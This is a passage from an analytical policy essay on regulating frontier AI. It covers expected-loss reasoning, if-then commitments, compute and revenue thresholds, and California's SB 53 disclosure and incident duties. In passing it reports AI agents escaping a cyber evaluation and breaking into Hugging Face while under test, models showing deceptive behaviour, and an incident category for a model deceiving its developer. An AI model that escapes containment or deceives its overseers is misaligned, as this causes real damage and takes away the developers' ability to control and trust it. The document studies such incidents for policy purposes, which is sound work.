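Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of liberty, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence for AI models limits freedom in this way, whereas publicly funding defences does not, but it is unclear how much weight to give this difference. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is a good way to choose among measures with few downsides, but it offers little help if only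 a restriction would work.

### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

An expected-loss calculation treats a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion a year. A rich country could absorb the certain loss indefinitely, but it could not reverse the deaths a catastrophe caused, and nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are on the internet. Expected losses therefore understate the case for caution when the harm is permanent. Regulation can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies because a medicine was delayed.

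Waiting can be valuable because officials can learn more about the risk. Suppose they think the annual risk, p, is equally likely to be 1% or practically zero, and a year of research will settle the question. The rules cost $20 billion a year and halve the risk, so they save $50 billion a year if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. The expected saving is $25 billion a year, which is more than the rules cost, so the simple test favours acting now. Over two years, though, the result depends on whether legislators can repeal the rules.

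| Expected net benefit, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now, repeal if there is no danger | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Wait a year, regulate if the danger is real | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Regulate now, never repeal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting is better than passing a rule that nobody can repeal, but worse than passing one that legislators will repeal if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Much of the argument for waiting is therefore that laws are hard to undo, which an expiry date would partly address.

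The example also assumes that the information arrives in time and that waiting for it does no harm. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for keeping the government's options open, points out that delay has risks. Its case for building state capacity now assumes, among other things, a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. People who reject that assumption have less reason to pay for preparation.

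### Risks that regulation adds

Rules can also make disaster more likely. If the yearly chance of disaster is p, and rules remove a fraction e of it but add a new yearly chance r, then oversight is worth its yearly cost C only when (p × e − r) × L > C, where L is the loss from a disaster. If p is 0.1%, narrow rules remove half of it, and L is $10 trillion, oversight that costs $2 billion a year stops being worthwhile once r exceeds 0.03 percentage points.

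Regulation can add risk by pushing development to countries with weaker safeguards. A rule on training gives a company a reason to move, while a rule on sales gives it little reason, since it would have to comply wherever it trained its models. Regulation can also add risk by concentrating development. If licensing leaves powerful AI in the hands of two or three companies, a single theft or bad decision can affect everybody. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* adds that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so giving them control may not make AI safer. Nobody has measured this added risk, but it is probably close to zero for a duty to publish test results and much higher for a system that lets only a few companies build advanced models.

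### Narrow rules now: Anthropic's case of October 2024

In *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic asked governments to act within eighteen months, arguing that AI was improving faster than legislatures work. The best score on a set of real programming problems had risen from under 2% to 49% in about a year. Anthropic warned that if legislators delayed, they might pass "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm.

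Anthropic wanted developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that they were accurate. It also wanted incentives to make those policies effective, and simple rules confined to the risks in question. The company saw little sense in regulating each use of AI separately, because one general-purpose model can summarise a contract or help with a cyberattack. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop. The proposal also suited Anthropic, which described policies like its own as a prototype for regulation.

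The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then California's SB 53 was in force and New York had passed the RAISE Act, but Congress had enacted nothing comparable and still has not. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* summarises a House discussion draft that would give the government's AI testing centre a statutory basis. State laws have thus given Anthropic the backstop and most of the disclosure it wanted, but outside checks will not be compulsory until Illinois's audits begin in 2027.

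The post's forecasts have been more accurate than its timetable. In 2023 the company warned of real cyber, chemical and biological risks within two or three years. The cyber warning came true, but the biological one remains unproven. The warning about knee-jerk regulation also looks accurate, since the Commerce Department improvised its order against Fable 5 about six weeks after the eighteen months ended. A statute might not have prevented that order, because the department would still have had its export powers. But the post's claim that the window for prevention was "closing fast" looks exaggerated, because states kept legislating and no mass-casualty disaster has occurred.

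Anthropic's experience with its own policy is an argument against detailed early rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while the requirements omit some of the biggest risks. He says this happened several times with the policy, which Anthropic had offered as a prototype. A legislature may need years to make corrections that a company can make in weeks.

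Anthropic has also become more demanding, at least in public. In 2024 it promised a large reduction in risk for a small compliance burden, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to improve their models more slowly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubts that Anthropic's lobbying matches this position. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October 2026. That draft would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

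### Evidence first

People can accept that AI is dangerous and still want more evidence before binding rules are imposed. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) assumes the risk is real and examines where exactly it arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. Amodei's 95% figure is the best support for this position, because it shows that even a company that knows its own models well failed to predict which precautions would matter.

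Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first. It also cites some evidence that progress had slowed, but METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest otherwise.

Policymakers can help produce evidence while they wait for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want research on how criminals actually use AI, about which surprisingly little is known, and SB 53's disclosure duties also produce some evidence. The weakness of waiting is that nobody has said how much evidence would be enough, so legislators can always ask to wait another year.

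### If-then commitments

A conditional rule sets the standard in advance. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, works through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger, or tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists are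 highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model.

If a rule requires safeguards only when testing finds a dangerous ability, its cost depends on the danger. Suppose testing costs $0.5 billion a year and the safeguards $20 billion. If the dangerous ability never appears, the rule costs only $0.5 billion a year. Sceptics and worriers can support the same rule because each side expects its cost to be roughly in proportion to the risk.

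It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but that would be unsafe. They can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but it may pass only because it has memorised similar questions. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, which would make the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

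People can also change what they treat as a tripwire. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a cautious person in 2020 might have committed to a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done so, and development continued. Perhaps people learned that the behaviour was less dangerous than it had sounded, or perhaps they got used to it. A statute would be harder to change than a voluntary promise like the one Anthropic dropped, but it would also keep a badly chosen tripwire in place for longer.

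*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) would replace most single thresholds with requirements that tighten gradually, as capital rules do for banks. The proposal covers models that developers use internally. One of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems and users it can reach. If a developer connects the power-grid model to more systems and its reach factor goes from 0.1 to 0.8, the score rises eightfold and the developer must test the model more, isolate it more or roll it out more slowly. A perfectly isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum score for very capable models. That minimum is necessary because isolation can fail, as it did in July when agents escaped from a cyber evaluation. Gradual requirements give companies less reason to keep a model just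 below a threshold, but nobody has yet tried them on a real developer.

### Resilience and existing law

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That means helping utilities fix their software before attackers exploit it, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work no matter who built the attacker's model. They would also keep existing law in place, although they accept that liability has limits.

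The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against restricting models mainly on the grounds that the restrictions do not last. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments can slow because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and the paper estimates that freely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps research itself.

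They also point to software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they have become part of ordinary defence because defenders use them too. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

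The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is different from other technologies because it develops abilities its makers did not foresee. The events of 2026 partly support him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage while still under test, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* expects dangerous systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusts them with important ones.

Resilience is also less of an alternative than it first appears, because somebody has to pay for it. It faces the same break-even test, with taxpayers and utilities bearing more of the cost, C. The authors themselves complain that the federal government has done little of the necessary work. Defence may also be much harder in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage. Vaccinating a country takes far longer than updating a utility's software, which can be done overnight.

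### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the most powerful AI systems. The bill would also temporarily pause advanced development, after which a new federal department would have to approve advanced systems before their release. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), some employees of leading laboratories support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it is unlikely to pass.

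The best argument for a ban is that checking models one at a time may not work. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think scientists cannot reliably determine what a model may become able to do. If they are right, an approval system would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

Supporters of a pause also have a much larger loss in mind than $10 trillion. A pause that cost $500 billion a year and halved the risk of a $10 trillion disaster would break even only if the probability of that disaster, p, were 10%. If the loss were a hundred times larger, a probability of 0.1% would be enough. People who fear human extinction may consider even that value of L too low.

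A ban on superintelligence has to define the term, which is difficult. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably describe models already on sale. The sponsors' release at introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Officials would have to detect that ability before a system used it, so a ban would still require testing.

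Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make it safe. His company would lose a great deal from a pause, but the worry about other countries is reasonable. To address it, the sponsors would seek international agreements and use export controls. If those failed, the ban would bind only developers that the United States could regulate.

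### Where the positions divide

The five positions depend on different claims about the world. In each row, supporters of the first position accept the claim, and supporters of the second reject or doubt it.

| Positions | Claim in dispute |
|---|---|
| Narrow rules now / evidence first | The risks are clear enough for legislators to target them |
| Narrow rules now / if-then commitments | Duties are worth their cost before a model shows a dangerous capability |
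| Narrow rules now / resilience | Holding back a few developers buys enough time to matter |
| Narrow rules now / ban | Careful developers can make even the most powerful systems safe |
| If-then commitments / evidence first | People can choose the right trigger and response in advance |
| If-then commitments / resilience | Tests of a model can show how dangerous it will be in use |
| If-then commitments / ban | Some set of safeguards would be enough for any capability |
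| Evidence first / resilience | More research will settle whether to restrict developers |
| Evidence first / ban | Warning signs will come before any irreversible disaster |
| Resilience / ban | Society can recover from the worst that AI is likely to do |

A person can reasonably take different positions on different risks. The case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models as attackers, and weakest for a system that nobody can switch off. The camps also agree on some measures that impose little burden, since Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

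The claim about warning signs has gained some support in 2026, because the break-ins alarmed developers without killing anyone. There may not be the same chance to learn in biology, where the first clear sign that a model can help make a pathogen could be an epidemic.

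## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

Supporters of narrow rules usually call them "targeted". The word can mean that a rule addresses few risks, covers few models, binds few companies or imposes few duties. California's SB 53 is narrow in all four respects, but a rule can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The proposed ban on superintelligence would cover very few models but impose the strictest duty, which is not to build them. The EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of real people addresses a single harm but binds companies of every size.

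Any coverage rule will catch some developers whose models add no severe risk and miss some whose models do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call these false positives and false negatives, and note that people differ over which they would rather tolerate. (Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI.) The choice should depend on the duty the rule imposes. Making a harmless start-up publish a short report wastes a few days, whereas making it wait for a licence could ruin it. A legislature can therefore set a low threshold for light duties and a higher one for heavy duties.

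### Compute, capability, size and use

A training-compute threshold covers a model if training it took more than a fixed number of operations. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate that number before training starts. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to aim for ones that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is easy to apply early but hard for outsiders to verify, because the records of a training run stay inside the company.

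A capability threshold covers a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous, or that it performs well enough in general. This kind of threshold is closest to what legislators care about. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. In a year of fast progress, many new models will beat the previous year's best score and so be covered, but in a slow year only the very best will. A specialised model with one dangerous skill and poor general scores would fall outside this definition, so Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate tests for particular risks.

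Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise the more serious problem that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings the developer under the law. These abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. The incentive not to look is weaker if another criterion, such as compute, determines who must test, and the results determine only who must meet further requirements.

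A size threshold covers developers whose revenue or spending exceeds a set amount. It exempts companies that cannot afford compliance staff, and an accountant can check whether a developer meets it. But a company below the threshold can still build a dangerous model. A revenue test also misses a laboratory that is funded by investors and has nothing to sell yet.

A use threshold covers AI used in particular activities, such as hiring or lending, regardless of who built it. It can cover far more than its drafters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined an AI "decision" so broadly that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed a written impact assessment, because an algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

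Basing the rules on a model's use also works poorly for severe risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in an internal evaluation, so no customer was using them. Even after release, a utility that buys the power-grid model is unlikely to detect a dangerous tendency the model acquired in training.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers can estimate the compute of a planned training run with a simple formula:

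C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

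| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Small | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

The large model is just over the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois use, while the small one would need about 56 times more compute to reach it. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use, so a model with several trillion parameters can need no more compute than the large one here.

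The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The three state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan put these later stages at 10–20% of total training compute and rising. Counting them can decide whether a law applies, because the laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If pretraining takes 0.9 × 10^26 operations and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If they make up 10%, the total is exactly 10^26, which is not.

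Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a statute would have to settle. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether that computation counts. It is also unclear how to treat a run that fails halfway and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after its release. Two states with the same compute threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one and not in the other. A company near the threshold will prefer the answers that keep it exempt.

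### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ r^t after t years, so the compute needed would fall to a tenth after 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years. The rate is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, so the table shows three possible rates.

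| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the grid model only just exceeds a threshold of 10^26 this year, an equally capable model will fall below that threshold next year at any of these rates. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would still cover such models for about two years at the slowest rate, but only seven months at the fastest. The last column shows how long it would take before the small model in the earlier example could have the same skill.

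The biggest training runs keep growing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A fixed threshold therefore misses new, efficient models with dangerous capabilities that earlier models already had, and it catches large models that are no longer exceptional. Raising the threshold corrects the second error but worsens the first, while lowering it does the opposite. A single number cannot track both the advancing frontier and a fixed level of danger. California chose to track the frontier, and its legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later need separate legislation.

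When a law sets its threshold in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with prices, even if the law is not amended. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Suppose a chip that can perform a thousand trillion operations a second rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed. Then $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the rental price halves, the same money buys 1.44 × 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, the bill would stop covering ordinary models, but it would also stop covering dangerous ones sooner.

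### Ways around a compute threshold

Even without general progress in efficiency, a developer can get a capable model from a small training run, for example through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's answers and gains part of its skill. The state laws count the compute used in a model's original training run and later modifications, but their definitions do not mention the compute used to train the larger model. On a plain reading, a small model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 operations counts as only that, even if the larger model took 1.2 × 10^26.

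A company can also start from another developer's published model. The state laws count the compute used for the original training as well as for later changes, so a modified frontier model can still be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A company that spends 10^23 operations removing the safeguards from another developer's open-weight model therefore does not seem to be a frontier developer, even though the resulting model may be a frontier model.

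A model can also make up for less training by using more computation when it answers a question, either working for longer or producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that with enough computation in use, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24. OpenAI's o1 model made this approach prominent in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. But the extra computation costs money with every use, so this method helps a well-funded attacker more than a lone amateur.

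Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, go further and argue that compute is a poor guide to danger. They note that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and that Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that complied with American export limits. The Ukrainian example is weaker than it looks, because laws on general-purpose models aren't meant to cover narrow military systems. The Chinese example matters more, since those models are general-purpose. Ansari's more moderate conclusion, that compute is a useful first filter but not sufficient on its own, seems right.

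### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by basing coverage on the company. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They leave open how heavy the duties should be. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

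One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that AI resembles banking more than medicine. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulating each drug makes sense. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so American law largely regulates the bank. Frontier models are more like a bank's products because they change constantly and their safety depends on how the company monitors them, protects them and combines them with other software.

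Some severe risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. A developer might also own a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. A law that applies only to individual models would miss this risk, but a law that covers the company could require it to assess the models together.

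A company-based rule also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or sells, and sooner if it made a decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

One objection is that companies could avoid the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that such splitting would be easy to spot. SB 53 already adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates.

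They admit they have less to say about dangerous models built by small companies. A spending threshold becomes outdated, just as a compute threshold does. If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop this year and the cost falls sixfold a year, a company could develop it for about $170 million next year without coming under the law. The threshold would still cover the companies most likely to develop new dangerous capabilities, but it would miss companies that later reproduce them at much lower cost.

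The sample wording also brings back part of the definitional problem, because it counts research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could argue for years about whether its work fits. The case for giving the company a central place is still strong, especially when the worry is about what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released.

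The three state laws compromise by using compute to decide which models count and revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York moved in this direction when it replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. But the published safety framework that these laws require applies only to a company's frontier models. A large developer's small distilled model can therefore fall outside the framework, whereas a fully company-based rule would cover it.

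### The thresholds compared

The state definitions are nearly identical. New York's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), and the engrossed Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), both repeat California's figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the signed Illinois act closely follows those of California and New York. The act's audit duty starts only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

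The EU uses both compute and capability to decide which general-purpose models have "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model qualifies if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides that it has them. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to qualify, though its provider can try to rebut this. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials cannot evaluate every model. GPT-4, released in 2023, already exceeded the threshold.

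In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed using the EU's compute figure together with a size test. It wants an agency to review the criteria every year and says a capability threshold may make sense later.

| Measure | Compute test | Size test | Capability test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | High-impact capabilities, shown by evaluation or found by the Commission | Caputo |
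| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million gross revenue, for heavier duties | None | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | None | New York State Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | None | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act | None reported | None reported | None reported | Broadband Breakfast |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | None reported | Broadband Breakfast |
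| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Possible later | Anthropic |

It is unsettled which developers and models the FRONTIER Act covers. Broadband Breakfast describes the Act's duties but gives no threshold for who must meet them, and in late November one sponsor's revised version existed only as a summary.

The AI Kill Switch Act has two gaps. If "the system" means a particular model, a new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it when it was newest and least understood. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased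 model. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it.

Anthropic's size test would spare most start-ups, which counts against the charge that it wants rules in order to burden small rivals. The alternative test of research spending would cover a rich competitor with no sales, but the state laws miss such companies, which is a good reason to have the test. Gupta and Reddie criticize technical thresholds more broadly, arguing that when rules depend on infrastructure that a few companies own, those companies gain influence over which risks officials notice and what evidence they see.

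### Five test cases

Five examples with imaginary developers show how the thresholds work. Each example stipulates the danger in advance, which a real regulator could not do.

| Developer and model | Training compute | Money | Severe risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with the grid model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $20 billion revenue from AI | Yes |
| Start-up with an accounting model | 3 × 10^25 | $20 million revenue, $200 million spending | No |
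| University with a model for historians | 1.1 × 10^26 | $4 billion revenue, none from AI | No |
| Small firm with a distilled model that can attack substations | 1.8 × 10^24 | $5 million revenue | Yes |
| Foreign company with an open-weight model that has the same skill | 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion revenue, $600 million from AI | Yes |

All five models are general-purpose, although two have a specialised use. The university spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI, and the foreign company earns nothing from the model itself, because it gives the model away. The results for the Kill Switch Act use the chip price from the earlier example. The FRONTIER Act is missing because its threshold is unknown.

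| Developer | EU AI Act | Three state laws | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Rightly caught | Rightly caught | Rightly caught, perhaps a year late | Rightly caught |
| Start-up | Wrongly caught | Rightly missed | Rightly missed | Rightly missed |
| University | Wrongly caught, unless exempt as research | Wrongly caught | Rightly missed | Rightly missed |
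| Small firm | Wrongly missed, unless the Commission steps in | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed |
| Foreign company | Rightly caught | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Rightly caught |

The start-up has a fair complaint against the EU. It can try to rebut the presumption, but preparing the argument will cost money that a large competitor would hardly notice. If it later trained a model above 10^26, the state laws would burden it less, since they impose only the lighter duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

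Most strangely, the university could be a "large frontier developer" with the same duties as OpenAI, because the state laws count gross revenue from any source, including tuition and hospital income. A state university might not be covered in New York and Illinois, whose definitions of a "person" end with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York's act also has a separate section of exceptions. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposes, would solve the problem more simply. Still, nobody would know that a model that large was harmless until someone tested it, so a duty to test it is easier to defend than the full set of duties.

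The foreign company escapes the state laws because it trained efficiently. If it had used 2 × 10^26 operations, all three laws would have applied on paper, since they cover any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states, according to Crowell & Moring. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it deploys a frontier model in New York, even in part. But a state cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no American assets, or check how much compute it used in another country.

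Anthropic's framework misclassifies only one of these cases, but small changes to the cases would produce more errors. If the foreign company earned $400 million from AI and spent $800 million on research, it would fall outside that framework too.

No fixed threshold works well for the small firm with the distilled model. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would cover that model, but also a great many harmless ones. The better solution is to let a regulator designate a model based on its capabilities, as the European Commission already can. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to trigger the rules, and officials with the expertise to grant quick exemptions. This discretion would need the safeguards that the order against Fable 5 lacked, such as a published standard and a hearing for the developer.

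Designation works only if the regulator learns that the model exists. A small firm that has never tested its model's ability to attack substations may not know the model has that ability, and an anonymous developer will not report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous models that spread well behind the frontier, though they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

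## Disclosure duties and independent audits

The lightest requirement a law can place on the developers it covers is to disclose information. Disclosure lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it has promised. An auditor makes the same comparison using records the public never sees.

### What disclosure can achieve

If the developer of the power-grid model publicly promises not to release it unless filters block 99% of requests for help with attacking substations, employees can point to the promise and customers can ask for the test result. Managers could quietly drop a promise that only they knew about. If the law also forbids false statements, inventing a result becomes risky. Legislators can use published results as evidence for later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for this kind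 of transparency.

But the company still decides what to promise, and it could have promised 80%. Readers may also be unable to judge the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports rarely give a test's exact conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details confidential. For example, attackers would also read an exact explanation of how the grid model's filters worked.

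Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act (SB 53) against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the act provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. This conclusion is a little harsh, because developers must also publish results of their risk assessments, but the act does not require anyone outside the company to check them.

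### SB 53, duty by duty

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed three months later. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the law's duties.

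The main document is the safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how it uses national and international standards, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, and what safeguards it then applies. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It can weaken the framework without anyone's consent, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. For example, the grid model's developer could lower its target from 99% to 80% this way.

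Every frontier developer must also publish a report on each new model with basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add the results of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty is one of the few that apply before a model is released.

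Developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

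Whistleblower protection matters because outsiders cannot see most violations. A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once the employee shows a violation on the balance of the evidence, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. The court may also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. But the act mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices that someone has switched off the grid model's filters may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

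Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties for the other duties, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The larger company will probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

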